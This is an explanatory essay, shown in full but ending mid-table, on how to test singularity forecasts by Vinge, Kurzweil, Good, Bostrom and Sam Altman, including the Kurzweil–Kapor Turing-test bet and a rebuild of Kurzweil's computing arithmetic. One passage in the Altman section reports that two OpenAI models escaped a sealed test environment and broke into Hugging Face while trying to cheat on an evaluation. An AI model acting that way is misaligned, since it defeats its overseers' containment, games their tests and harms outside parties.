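# How to judge forecasts of a technological singularity: science, projection or ideology

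## What singularity forecasts claim and who has made them

A technological singularity is a forecast point at which machine intelligence, or technical change more broadly, outruns people's ability to follow or predict it. Vernor Vinge, an American computer scientist and science-fiction writer, gave the idea its current name in the early 1980s. Ray Kurzweil, an inventor who has worked in artificial intelligence (AI) since the 1960s, made it famous with a series of books. He forecasts that machines will match human intelligence by 2029 and that the singularity will occur in 2045.

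In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a graphed equation runs off to infinity and stops giving useful results. Physicists' models of a black hole have such a point at the centre, as SF Encyclopedia's *Singularity* explains. Vinge had the black hole in mind when he predicted, in *Omni* magazine in January 1983, a turn in human history "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time" at a black hole's centre. That passage is the earliest citation in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry.

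Nearly every forecast also uses the terms artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that matches people across nearly all intellectual tasks, though each forecaster defines it differently. Kurzweil told the radio programme Science Friday that he means a computer that can do basically anything a human can. The political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025), in *Making AI Inevitable*, define it as AI that matches or surpasses human-level intelligence "across a range of different tasks", so a system could meet their definition years before it met Kurzweil's. Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks.

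As of December 2026, the strongest AI systems often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have settled several famous open problems in mathematics. They also do a growing share of the research at the companies that build them. Kurzweil's forecast for 2029 is a little over two years away, so anyone judging it now can expect to see whether it was right.

### Four claims under one name

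The AI theorist Yudkowsky (2007) complained that people kept mashing three separate ideas into "Singularity paste": accelerating change, the intelligence explosion and the event horizon. Kurzweil's forecast that people will merge with machines is a fourth idea.

Accelerating change is the claim that technical progress makes further progress faster, so that each generation sees more of it than the last. In the strong form, progress follows curves smooth enough to predict when future inventions will arrive. Kurzweil holds this view, and in his law of accelerating returns he argues that technical progress grows exponentially, doubling at regular intervals, because each advance speeds up the next. Such growth doesn't require a thinking machine, since the world's industrial power could double every ten years for two centuries without anyone building one.

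An intelligence explosion is a loop in which AI improves AI, so that each round of improvement comes faster than the last. It could start even after decades of stagnation in computing, if one laboratory built a machine that was good at designing machines. Technology in general could also keep accelerating without an intelligence explosion, if each gain in intelligence made the next one much harder to find.

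The horizon claim is that people cannot foresee what minds smarter than ours would do, just as a person cannot say where Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, will move without playing chess as well as it does. This difficulty would arise even with a machine that was only somewhat cleverer than people and never improved itself. The strong version of the claim, that the future becomes absolutely unpredictable, looks overstated even for chess, since a spectator who could not guess a single move could still have bet sensibly on the winner. People can also believe in an intelligence explosion without accepting the horizon claim. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, gave an early version of the explosion argument and then described the aftermath: giant monthly strides in medicine, overpopulation, unemployment, and preferably a single machine under the control of the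 United Nations.

Merger is the forecast that people will extend their brains by joining them to machine intelligence. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993) treats something like it as one of four routes to the singularity: computers might "wake up", large networks might do so, interfaces might become so intimate that their users count as superhumanly intelligent, or biologists might improve the brain directly. Vinge therefore sees merging as a way to reach the singularity, whereas Kurzweil sees it as close to being the singularity itself. In either case, the merger forecast is separable from the others, because machines could advance rapidly without anyone connecting to them, and surgeons could fit useful brain implants even if AI never reached the human level.

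Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, attributes much of the confusion in public debate to this last distinction. Writers usually present the machine version as a threat to human existence and the human version as a triumph over disease and ageing, but use the same word for both. Eden also gives the example of the physicist Eric Chaisson, who agrees that change is accelerating and that superintelligence may come, but denies that its arrival would be a break in history. He argues that on a cosmic scale it need be no more important than the earlier appearances of complex systems.

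The modest versions of these ideas support one another, as Yudkowsky says of his three, but the strong versions contradict one another. Suppose a forecaster describes the year 2099 by extending Moore's law, the steady doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of smarter-than-human AI. The strong horizon claim implies that nobody can describe 2099, while the strong explosion claim implies that the curve will steepen once machines do the designing. Evidence about one claim also does not necessarily bear on the others. For example, a chart of falling chip prices is relevant to acceleration but hardly at all to merger.

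### From Henry Adams to Nick Bostrom

People extrapolated curves of this kind before electronic computers existed. In *A Law of Acceleration*, a 1904 chapter of his memoir, the American historian Henry Adams used world coal output to measure progress and estimated that it had doubled about every ten years between 1840 and 1900. He checked this rate against steamships by starting with the 30,000 horsepower of a 1905 ocean liner and halving it for each earlier decade. This gave him 234 horsepower for 1835, which he thought accurate enough. He wrote that, at this pace, Americans alive in 2000 would control unlimited power.

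Five years later, Adams gave a date in his essay "The Rule of Phase Applied to History", in the collection *The Degradation of the Democratic Dogma*. The essay divides the past into phases, each lasting the square root of the previous phase's length in years. A Religious Phase of 90,000 years is followed by a Mechanical Phase of 300 years, which Adams dated from 1600 to 1900. An Electric Phase of about 17 years would then end in 1917, and a final phase of about four years would bring thought to "the limit of its possibilities" in 1921. Adams also tried ending the Mechanical Phase in 2000, which makes the last two phases 20 years and about four and a half years long and moves the end to about 2025.

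It is hard to tell how seriously Adams meant this. The phase lengths barely change, yet the final date moves by 104 years, because it depends almost entirely on the year in which he chose to end one phase. He had no measurement to fix that year or to establish the rule itself. In the 1904 chapter he had already used a formula of squares, remarking that it was simple and convenient and that any other would do as well.

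The use of "singularity" for a technological event is traced to the mathematician John von Neumann through Ulam (1958). In *John von Neumann 1903-1957*, Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Ulam did not date the conversation, and his sentence neither dates the singularity nor mentions intelligent machines. Vinge noticed that intelligent machines were missing and thought von Neumann meant only normal progress, whereas Vinge considered superhuman intelligence the essence of the singularity.

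I. J. Good, a British statistician, added intelligent machines to the idea of a singularity. In 1962 he guessed, "for what it is worth", that they would arrive in 1978. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any person. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and Good called the result an intelligence explosion. He now thought an ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not arrive within the twentieth century, which moved his deadline from 1978 to the end of the century.

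In his 1983 article, Vinge gave the timing of the singularity only as "soon". His 1993 essay opened with "within thirty years". The writer Charles Platt had pointed out that AI enthusiasts had been making claims like this for the previous thirty years, so Vinge added fixed dates, writing that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Critics have sometimes dropped this hedge. Popular Science's *The End Is A.I*, which attacks the singularity as a kind of faith, gave his view as 2023, or 2030 at the absolute latest. Vinge also considered that he might be wrong, in a 2007 talk listed in his *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* as "What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen?"

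Kurzweil has published his forecasts in four books. In 1990 he predicted that a computer would beat the best human chess player by 2000, which happened in 1997, according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). In 1999 he forecast AGI by 2029. *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) forecast the singularity itself, a merger of human and artificial intelligence, for the mid-2040s. He derives such dates from long-term trends in computing power per dollar. *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024) keeps the same timetable. Publishers Weekly's review of that book quotes him as saying the merger would work through brain–computer interfaces that extend the neocortex, the brain's outer layer, with virtual neurons in the cloud.

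According to the publisher's summary on Penguin's page for *The Singularity is Nearer*, people will enhance their intelligence a millionfold by 2045. *Machines of Loving Grace* quotes Kurzweil as saying "a billion fold" for the same year. The figures differ by a factor of a thousand, but neither has a unit, so it is not obvious what anyone could measure in 2045 to tell them apart.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, then at Oxford, shifted the discussion toward the dangers with *Superintelligence* (2014), which describes how a superintelligent AI might emerge, behave and threaten humanity. Brundage (2015) reviewed the book for the journal *Futures* and found it much more rigorous than the earlier literature. Bostrom did not commit to a year. In polls that he and Vincent Müller ran in 2012 and 2013, AI researchers gave even odds of human-level AI by some point between 2040 and 2050.

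Bostrom also holds his forecast less firmly than Vinge and Kurzweil do. Fisher and Severini call people "strong transformationalists" if they think the change is inevitable and "weak" ones if they think it is merely likely. They class Kurzweil and the Vinge of 1993 as strong. Bostrom is their example of a weak one, because in 2009 he said the outcome depended on current technological trends continuing and on superintelligence being feasible, and acknowledged that neither was guaranteed.

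| Forecaster | Main claim | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adams, 1909 | Acceleration | Thought reaches its limit | 1921, or about 2025 |
| Von Neumann, in Ulam, 1958 | Acceleration, horizon | "Essential singularity" | None |
| Good, 1962 | Explosion | Machines transform science | 1978 |
| Good, 1965 | Explosion | Ultraintelligent machine | By 2000, more probably than not |
| Vinge, 1993 | Horizon, explosion | Greater-than-human intelligence | 2005 to 2030 |
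| Kurzweil, 1999 | Acceleration | AGI | 2029 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 and 2024 | Acceleration, merger | Singularity | About 2045 |
| Bostrom, 2014 | Explosion | Superintelligence | No single year |

### Science, projection, ideology and promotion

People arguing over these forecasts quickly start to question each other's motives. Fisher and Severini cite the investor Marc Andreessen, who calls AI pessimists "naive ideologues" or "self-interested opportunists". They also cite the critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, who argue that the optimists' vision is based less on science than on a political ideology friendly to authoritarianism. Such labels are useful only if readers can tell what in a forecast's text would justify each one.

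A forecast is scientific to the extent that its author measures something, proposes a mechanism, and names an observation that would count against the claim. A projection states only what follows if a measured trend continues, without proving that it will. A projection is respectable as long as it keeps that condition. Adams's coal figures were a projection, but he dropped the condition when he called the trend a law as definite as any in mechanics.

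Ideology means beliefs about history and value that serve a group's aims or identity and that the group shields from contrary evidence. In a forecast, the signs would be an outcome presented as inevitable, or a missed date that believers explain away without losing confidence. A forecast is promotion when someone makes it wholly or partly to win money, recruits, attention or policy. Evidence of promotion lies outside the text, in who gains if people believe the forecast now, whether or not it comes true. Sceptical forecasts can also be ideological or promotional, since a critic can have a following to please or a book to sell.

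Projection describes a forecast's grounds, ideology describes how people hold it, and promotion describes why they make it, so one forecast can be all three and still come true. Vinge's 1993 essay is a mixed case. He based his date largely on the steady curve of hardware progress, which is projection. He also predicted that if he was wrong about machine minds, hardware performance would begin to level off in the early 2000s. Naming a result that would count against him was scientific and fairly brave. Elsewhere he wrote that if the singularity can happen, it will, even if every government in the world fears it. He supported this with an argument about competition, but the claim is close to untestable. He also used his appearance at a symposium co-sponsored by NASA to urge researchers toward human–computer interfaces, which is mild and open promotion. Each part of the essay needs its own test,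 because a single verdict on the whole would be wrong about some of it.

The first step in judging a forecast is to state its claim so that it could turn out false, and the second is to rebuild its numbers from the forecaster's own inputs. The third is to test the shape of the growth curve and the mechanism by which AI is supposed to speed up its own improvement, and to check separately any forecast that humans will merge with machines. The fourth is to score the dated predictions that have already come due, long-range and recent, from enthusiasts and sceptics. The charge of ideology and the forecaster's interests are considered only after these steps.

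## Stating a forecast so that it can turn out false

Scoring a singularity forecast requires an event, a date, a probability, and a resolution criterion, which is a rule fixed in advance for judging the forecast true or false. Kurzweil's forecast for 2045 has a date but no probability and no rule for deciding whether people have merged with machines.

### Four classes of prediction

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) defines a prediction as anything that constrains what people expect of the future, and sorts predictions about AI into four classes: timelines, scenarios, plans, and a mixed class of "issues and metastatements".

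A timeline gives a date for a milestone, so anyone can score it when the date arrives if the milestone is clear. Armstrong and Sotala thought that Kurzweil's prediction of a computer passing the Turing test by 2029 needed no rewording, but warned that a forecast of an "Omega point" in 2040 would need careful reading to establish what counted as one. They were probably too generous to Kurzweil, since people have already disagreed about what counts as passing.

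A scenario is a conditional claim, such as that human-level AI will cause mass unemployment if it is easy to copy and cheap to run. Good's intelligence explosion is also a scenario, because it describes what would follow if someone built an ultraintelligent machine. The dates he predicted for that machine were wrong, but this does not refute the conditional claim. A plan is also a conditional claim, that a method such as scanning a brain and simulating it will work if someone carries it out. A failed attempt counts against a plan only if the plan specifies how much effort a fair attempt requires.

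Issues and metastatements are claims about the whole field, including claims that something is impossible. The physicist David Deutsch, for example, holds that nobody can build an AI without a fundamentally new understanding of epistemology, the theory of knowledge. One AI built without it would refute him, but repeated failures would not prove him right. Many sceptical forecasts have this form, so they have no deadline by which they can be judged.

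Sometimes a reader can extract a testable claim from an untestable one. The philosopher J. R. Lucas argued in 1961 that AI is impossible because a machine could not recognise the truth of its own Gödel sentence, a statement that a formal system can express but not prove. His argument puts no limit on what a machine might do. Armstrong and Sotala replace it with the weaker prediction that self-reference will cause trouble for advanced AI. They advise looking for the most reasonable testable version, and warn against picking one that is easy to defend or to attack. Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2014) note in *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* that the new version usually rules out fewer futures but is more likely to be true.

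### Sam Altman's singularity

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, has described the timing of the singularity in three different ways in eighteen months. In June 2025 he wrote in *The Gentle Singularity*, "We are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started." In a podcast interview released on 25 July 2026 he said, "We are now, like, in the singularity" (Quiroz-Gutierrez 2026, *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Fortune). In a podcast released on 6 December he said that humanity was "on the eve of the singularity" (Sanders 2026, *Sam Altman says the 'AI Singularity' Is near*). Taken literally, the December statement contradicts the July one, because it places the singularity in the future.

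At least one of these statements ought to be wrong, but it is hard to say which. Days before the July interview, OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a sealed test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while trying to cheat on an evaluation. The commentators did not dispute these events but disagreed about whether they showed a singularity. Quiroz-Gutierrez thought they partly supported Altman. Brian Jackson, an analyst he interviewed, replied that in a real singularity the AI would also set its own goals and sustain itself. Riemer and Peter (2026), in *Sam Altman says we're 'in the singularity' with AI*, applied Vinge's definition and objected that the model had not improved itself, because it was identical before and after the break-in.

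News reports of Altman's remarks also defined "singularity" differently. ABC7 News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* described it as the point at which AI can improve itself. Quiroz-Gutierrez described it as AI surpassing humans, and Sanders as AI passing beyond human control and comprehension. A reader can therefore judge the July statement true or false by choosing a definition, without learning anything new about AI.

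The rebuttal by Riemer and Peter has a similar defect. They require machine intelligence to exceed human intelligence, but also argue that no single scale exists for comparing the two. If they are right about the scale, no machine could ever meet the requirement. Their other requirement, self-improvement, is more useful. They point out that today's models cannot change their own parameters while running, and that people still start every round of training. An observer could at least notice if a round of training began without a person starting it.

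Altman's essay leaves room for almost any outcome. It says the 2030s "may not be wildly different" in the most important ways but probably will be in other very important ways. It also describes progress as a smooth exponential curve that always looks vertical ahead and flat behind. An exponential curve looks that way from every point on it, so the description would fit 1926 as well as 2026.

The AI researcher Toby Walsh compares two formulas in *The Singularity May Never Be Near* (2016). The exponential 2^t grows quickly but has a finite value at every time t. The hyperbolic formula 1/(1 − t) equals 10 when t is 0.9 and 100 when t is 0.99, and it has no value at t = 1. Only the second contains a mathematical singularity, yet many believers in a technological singularity argue only for exponential growth. An exponential trend can't supply a date by itself, so the forecaster has to choose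 a level on the curve and explain why that level matters. Walsh adds that whether intelligence grows exponentially depends on the scale used to measure it. On a scale that counts doublings, for example, a millionfold increase is only about 20 steps.

Kurzweil at least says how large the change must be, though he gives no unit. JD Supra (2024), a legal news site, quotes his 2024 book as calling the millionfold gain from merging with AI the core of his definition. Nothing OpenAI's models did in 2026 is evidence for or against such a gain. Altman's claim that the singularity has begun and Kurzweil's forecast that it will come in 2045 could both be right, since they describe different events.

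The essay does contain better predictions. Altman wrote that 2026 would "likely see the arrival of systems that can figure out novel insights", and the year's AI proofs in mathematics fit that description on almost any reading. But he wrote only that 2027 "may" bring robots that can do tasks in the real world, so the prediction would not be wrong if they didn't arrive.

### The Kurzweil–Kapor bet

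In 2002, the software entrepreneur Mitchell Kapor bet Kurzweil that no computer would pass a Turing test by 2029. In this test, a judge exchanges text messages with people and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Under the terms of *Bet 1* (Kapor and Kurzweil, 2002), the $20,000 stake goes to the Electronic Frontier Foundation if Kapor wins and to the Kurzweil Foundation if Kurzweil does.

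*A wager on the Turing test* (Kurzweil, 2002) sets out the rules. A committee of three, with one person for each side and one from the middle ground, picks three judges and three human "foils" whom the judges do not know. Each judge interviews the computer and each foil for two hours, so one trial takes 24 hours. The computer must convince at least two judges that it is human. The judges also rank the candidates by how human they seem, and the computer's median rank must equal or beat that of at least two foils. A session has at least three trials, and the deadline is the end of 2029.

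These terms are much stricter than those of the tests that have made headlines. In 2014 the organisers of a University of Reading competition announced that a program called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test. Physics Today's *Competition claims a computer has passed the Turing test* (2014) notes that the program had posed as a 13-year-old Ukrainian boy, which helped to excuse its odd answers.

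*Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (Jones and Bergen, 2025) reports much stronger results. Each judge talked to a person and a machine at the same time, then picked the human. Judges chose OpenAI's GPT-4.5 over the real person 73% of the time. The expanded version, *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), adds a 15-minute test in which judges chose GPT-5 as the human 59% of the time.

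| Test | Judges | Time limit | Rule for passing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eugene Goostman, 2014 | 30 | 5 minutes | Fool judges more than 30% of the time | Organisers declared a pass |
| Jones and Bergen, first studies | Students and online workers | 5 minutes, two chats at once | Judges do no better than chance | GPT-4.5 passed |
| Jones and Bergen, later study | Online workers | 15 minutes, two chats at once | Judges do no better than chance | GPT-5 passed |
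| Kurzweil–Kapor | Three, whom the committee picks | 2 hours per candidate | Fool two judges and match two foils in rank | Open |

The winning versions of the models were instructed to behave like an introverted young person who uses slang. Without those instructions, GPT-4.5 won only 36% of its five-minute games. Judges also made small talk in 61% of those games, which is a gentler test than the one Kapor described, with "a smart judge bent on exposing" the machine.

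It is unclear how much two-hour interviews would change the outcome. *The Turing Test Is More Relevant Than Ever* (2025) argues for longer conversations and cites a series in which judges identified ChatGPT-4 in nine of ten tests. In the Jones and Bergen studies, judges chose Meta's LLaMa model over the human in 65% of five-minute games with online workers and 56% of 15-minute ones, a drop small enough that it could be due to chance. Jones and Bergen say that tests lasting an hour or more, or with expert judges, have yet to be done.

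The choice of judge matters at least as much, because the same text can pass with one judge and fail with another. In *Beyond pass or fail*, Zhao, Pansardi and colleagues (2026) showed judges pairs of written answers to questions about short stories, one by a person and one by an AI. They measured how well judges told the answers apart on a scale where zero means guessing. With GPT-5's answers, people scored 0.77 when looking for the AI's answer and 0.27 when looking for the human's. GPT-5 as the judge scored about 2 on both tasks. Kurzweil and Kapor's rules address this by requiring human judges who have no help from machine intelligence.

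The general rules do not say how many of the three trials the computer must pass. Suppose that each judge independently has a 59% chance of being wrong about the machine, and ignore the ranking requirement. The computer would have about a 63% chance of fooling at least two of the three judges in a single trial. Over three trials, its chance of success would be about 95% if it had to pass only one, and about 25% if it had to pass all three. The committee will have to settle the required number before the final session, preferably before anyone knows the results.

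The bet is still open. On the forecasting site Metaculus, the question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) stood at 85% in 2025, among 524 forecasters. If no AI passes before 2030, the 85% could still have been right, because events with an 85% chance fail to happen 15% of the time. A common way to score such forecasts is to square the gap between the probability and the outcome, counting the outcome as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. An 85% forecast then gets a penalty of 0.02 if the event happens and 0.72 if it doesn't. These penalties become informative over many forecasts.

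Kurzweil could also win the bet and still miss his forecast of AGI by 2029. In 2002 he argued that no machine could pass a properly designed Turing test without full human-level intelligence. According to JD Supra's summary, his 2024 book defines AGI as matching the best human experts in every field, which no single person has done. A machine might pass for an ordinary person long before it met that standard. A machine that did meet it might still lose the bet by knowing too much, since judges in Jones and Bergen's studies were often right when they identified the human by a gap in knowledge. The new definition makes Kurzweil's forecast harder to fulfil, so the change does not favour him. Still, anyone scoring him in 2029 should say whether they are scoring the bet or the AGI forecast.

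### Milestones, medians and most likely years

A good milestone does not depend on anyone's theory of intelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), by a group that forecasts AI progress, uses one called the Automated Coder. An AGI company reaches this milestone when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. This is a better test than the share of code that AI writes, because AI could write nearly all the code while the company still depended on its engineers to choose and check the work. But no company is likely to face that exact choice, so a bet on the milestone would need someone to judge what the company would do.

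The definition also stayed the same while the forecasts changed. Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the project's forecasters, moved his median date for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid 2028. He also cut his estimate of the time horizon it would need at 80% success from three years to one. A time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a stated success rate. If he had defined the milestone by its time horizon, this cut would have made his target easier to hit.

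*Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is a good model for stating a forecast that official statistics can settle. In August 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill and two others bet that US real GDP per person would be at least 15% above its previous peak in some quarter by the end of 2033. The peak must be at least a year old, and growth is measured from it so that a rebound from recession doesn't count. The terms name the data series, exclude AI systems from the population, and specify which official estimate decides a close call. MacAskill's side staked $60,000 against $240,000, so it breaks even at a 20% probability. The bet would not settle Altman's claim, however, because Altman, as quoted by Sanders, says that AI may lower GDP while making life much better.

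A single forecast date can be confusing because it may be either the most likely year or the median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2027, 20% in 2028, 15% in 2029 and 10% in 2030, and spreads the remaining 45% thinly over later years and "never". The most likely year, or mode, is 2028, but the chance of arrival by the end of 2028 is only 30%. The median, the year when the running total first reaches half, is 2030. The two differ because AGI can't arrive in the past but could be decades away. On Metaculus, the central estimate for when an AI would pass a long, adversarial Turing test was April 2029, with a range from about two and a half years earlier to more than four and a half years later.

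A reader who hears that 2028 is the most likely year may think AGI will probably arrive by then, and may call the forecast a failure in January 2029, even though the forecaster gave a 70% chance that AGI would not have arrived. Forecasters can exploit this confusion by quoting the most likely year to attract attention and falling back on the later median when that year passes. Kokotajlo's mid-2028 date is a median, so he thinks the Automated Coder is as likely to come after it as before it. A scenario with a year in its title, such as the AI Futures Project's *AI 2027*, describes one path, and that year need not be the forecasters' median. Someone who thinks AGI will probably never arrive has no median year.

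### A checklist and a rewritten forecast

- What would an observer see if the event had happened, and who decides a close case?
- If the claim is conditional, what would show that the condition has come about?
- What is the last day on which the event would count?
- How probable does the forecaster think it is? If there is only a year, is it the most likely year, the median or a deadline?
- What does the forecast rule out that a rival forecaster expects?
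- Has the event changed while the date stayed the same?

Altman's claim that we are in the singularity fails nearly all of these. One way to rewrite it is to test whether AI has begun to improve AI without people:

> By 31 December 2028, one AI company will have built two new models in succession without any person writing code, choosing data or selecting experiments. Each will beat its predecessor on at least 60 of 100 research tasks that an auditor sets after training ends. The second will take less time and no more computing power to build than the first. Both sides will name the auditor by March 2027, who will use the company's records to decide whether the forecast came true. The forecast's probability is 80%.

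Altman has given no figure, so the 80% is a guess at how confident someone should be if they say the process is already under way. Riemer and Peter would presumably give a far lower probability, so the result would count for one side and against the other. The new version covers only the intelligence explosion, not Kurzweil's merger. Altman might reject it as a reading of what he said. Armstrong and Sotala don't regard that as fatal, and Altman could then say which conditions he would change.

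## Rebuilding Kurzweil's dates from his own numbers

A date in a forecast usually comes from a calculation, and the quickest way to understand the date is to redo the calculation. This involves listing the inputs, noting whether the forecaster measured, estimated or simply chose each one, and then changing them one at a time to see how far the date moves. Kurzweil's dates of 2029 for AGI and 2045 for the singularity are good ones to practise on because he published nearly all his inputs.

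### The law of accelerating returns

Both dates assume that computing keeps getting cheaper exponentially. Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, accepts that no single technology can sustain this indefinitely. Each follows an S-curve, improving slowly, then very fast, then levelling off as it exhausts its potential. He argues that the overall trend continues because a new technology takes over as the old one nears its limit. His chart of 49 machines covers five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. He expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 at the latest, and three-dimensional circuits to take over.

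Kurzweil expects feedback to keep producing successors to each computing technology. In his simplest model, computing power per dollar (V) is proportional to the world's knowledge of how to build computers (W), so V = aW. Knowledge grows at a rate proportional to V, or dW/dt = bV, because better computers help engineers design better ones. The result is exponential growth with a constant doubling time. He then adds spending on computing (N), which also grows exponentially, so that dW/dt = bNV and the doubling time keeps shrinking. He calls this a double exponential. The last formula he prints isn't one, because it simplifies to an exponent in t², but the error doesn't affect his dates, which match a separate curve that he fitted to the data.

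He found the same acceleration in his chart. Computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001.

Kurzweil assumes that more computing always brings proportionally more knowledge, and his equations don't guarantee that a successor technology exists. The evidence for one is that computing has already moved to a new technology four times, which is decent support for a projection. However, the forecaster Theodore Modis disputes that the overall curve can avoid levelling off.

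### The arithmetic for 2045

AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015) reconstructs the 2045 calculation from the 2005 book. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys about 10^17 computations per second (cps). By then the world spends about $10^12 a year on computing, enough for a billion $1,000 purchases, so it adds 10^9 × 10^17 = 10^26 cps of new hardware every year. Ten billion human brains at 10^16 cps each also total 10^26 cps, so one year's new hardware matches the combined computing capacity of everyone alive.

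Kurzweil puts the singularity in the mid-2040s, when $1,000 alone buys 10^26 cps. A year's production is then 10^35 cps, a billion times the capacity of all human brains. He does not call the earlier milestone the singularity because he thinks it expands intelligence too little.

| Premise | Value | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Past price-performance | Doubling about every year by 2001 | Measured |
| Computing for $1,000, early 2030s | 10^17 cps | Estimated by extending the trend |
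| Computing for $1,000, mid-2040s | 10^26 cps | Estimated by assuming that the trend steepens |
| Yearly spending on computing | $10^12 by 2030 | Estimated |
| Number of people | 10^10 | Measured, then rounded up |
| Capacity of one brain | 10^16 cps | Estimated |
| Quantity to compare with brains | Hardware made in one year | Chosen |
| Threshold for a singularity | A billion times all human brains | Chosen |

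The threshold in the last row determines the year. AI Impacts finds it unclear why the events of the early 2030s would not already be a profound disruption, and suggests that a billionfold makes sense only as an upper bound on when something disruptive should have happened. If capacity grows at a constant exponential rate from parity in 2032 to a billionfold in 2045, a thousandfold threshold gives 2036 and a millionfold threshold gives 2041. Kurzweil could therefore have reached any year in that range from the same measurements by choosing a different threshold.

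AI Impacts also points out that the calculation compares all living brains with only one year's production of computing hardware, leaving out older machines that still work. Correcting this mistake hardly moves the date. In the chip-sales figures of the research group Epoch AI, all the AI chips sold from 2023 to 2025 have only about 1.4 times the computing performance of those sold in 2025 alone, because sales grew so fast. Counting the older chips would bring the threshold forward by about half a doubling period.

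Kurzweil's argument is less rigorous when he claims that machines with the same capacity as people would be more intelligent, because they are accurate and can always run at full speed. AI Impacts notes that having some advantages does not mean machines would have an advantage overall.

### If the brain estimate is wrong by a factor of 1,000

In 2001 Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection to get 2 × 10^16 calculations per second. For the 2005 book he scaled up from estimates for small regions of the brain. The roboticist Hans Moravec had estimated that a computer would need a billion instructions per second to do the retina's image processing. The brain weighs about 75,000 times as much as the tissue that does this processing, so the whole brain would need about 10^14 instructions per second. Similar calculations for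 hearing and the cerebellum gave 10^14 to 10^15, and Kurzweil rounded up to 10^16 to be cautious.

These figures are for reproducing what the brain does without simulating each neuron in detail. Kurzweil estimated that a detailed simulation would take 10^19 cps, a thousand times more. A thousandfold error is therefore a natural one to test, since the figures would be too low by that factor if only the detailed simulation worked.

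A factor of 1,000 is almost exactly ten doublings (2^10 = 1,024), so the delay is ten times the doubling time. In 2005 Kurzweil put the delay at about eight years, which implies a doubling about every ten months. If the doubling time were two years, the delay would be 20 years.

Kurzweil is right that his dates can survive large errors in the estimate of the brain's computing power. The date depends on the logarithm of that estimate, so an enormous error moves it by a decade or two. A small error in the doubling time moves the date more than a large error about the brain, because the doubling time multiplies every step of the calculation.

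### What $1,000 has actually bought

According to Epoch AI, buyers of AI chips at the end of 2025 got an average of about 1.4 trillion bit-operations per second for each dollar spent. That unit multiplies each operation by the number of bits it handles, so $1,000 bought about 0.9 × 10^14 operations per second on 16-bit numbers, or 1.8 × 10^14 on 8-bit ones. These are peak speeds for the chip alone, without a server, so if anything they overstate the computing power that $1,000 buys in practice.

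The 2005 book projected 10^16 calculations per second (cps) for $1,000 by 2025, and suggested that specialised circuits and borrowed idle machines could bring this forward to about 2020. Hardware fell short by a factor of roughly 100. The 2001 essay had projected 2 × 10^16 cps for $1,000 by around 2023. The 2023 chips listed in *Super exponential versus exponential growth in compute price* offered between 5 × 10^13 and 1.3 × 10^14 cps for $1,000, which is 150 to 400 times less. Inflation accounts for less than a factor of two of either gap.

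The price of computing did keep falling fast. In Epoch AI's series for 2023 to 2025, performance per dollar doubled every 1.7 years, with a plausible range of 1.4 to 2.3. It barely rose until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips.

Older data show slower improvement. Epoch AI's *Trends in GPU price-performance* covers graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that run most AI, from 2006 to 2021. It found that performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years for GPUs in general and every 2.07 years for those used in machine learning. AI Impacts' *Recent trend in the cost of computing* found that it doubled every 3.7 years at the cheap end of the market up to early 2017.

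Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?*, report that GPU speed doubled every 1.43 years for 16-bit arithmetic and every 1.67 years for 32-bit. Release prices also doubled about every five years, so speed per dollar doubled roughly every 2 to 2.5 years. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, conclude that the cost of computation has continued to fall rapidly, though more slowly since the mid-2010s.

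Kurzweil reports faster progress. In the opening pages of his 2024 book, which Penguin offers as a sample, he writes that a dollar buys about 11,200 times as much computing as in 2005, after inflation, and gives a doubling time of about sixteen months. Part of the gap arises because his chart tracks the best price-performance that any machine achieved, while Epoch AI's recent series averages over everything sold. *Will our children become cyborgs?* (2024), a programmer's review of the book, notes that the chart's last two points are Google's TPUs, which customers could only lease, so someone had to estimate their price.

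Narrower number formats may explain some of the rest. An AI chip can do more operations per second when each handles fewer bits, and neural networks tolerate this well. But Del Sozzo and colleagues warn that mixing formats inflates estimates of progress and that the narrowing is unlikely to continue. The newest chips already support 4-bit numbers, so only two more halvings are possible. Their findings also give Kurzweil some support, because GPUs outpaced Moore's law partly through circuits specialised for AI, which looks much like a successor technology arriving on time.

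The table starts from 10^14 operations per second for $1,000 at the end of 2025. Reaching the 10^26 used in the 2045 calculation takes 40 doublings.

| Doubling time | Source of the rate | Delay if a brain needs 1,000 times more | Year when $1,000 buys 10^26 cps |
|---|---|---|---|
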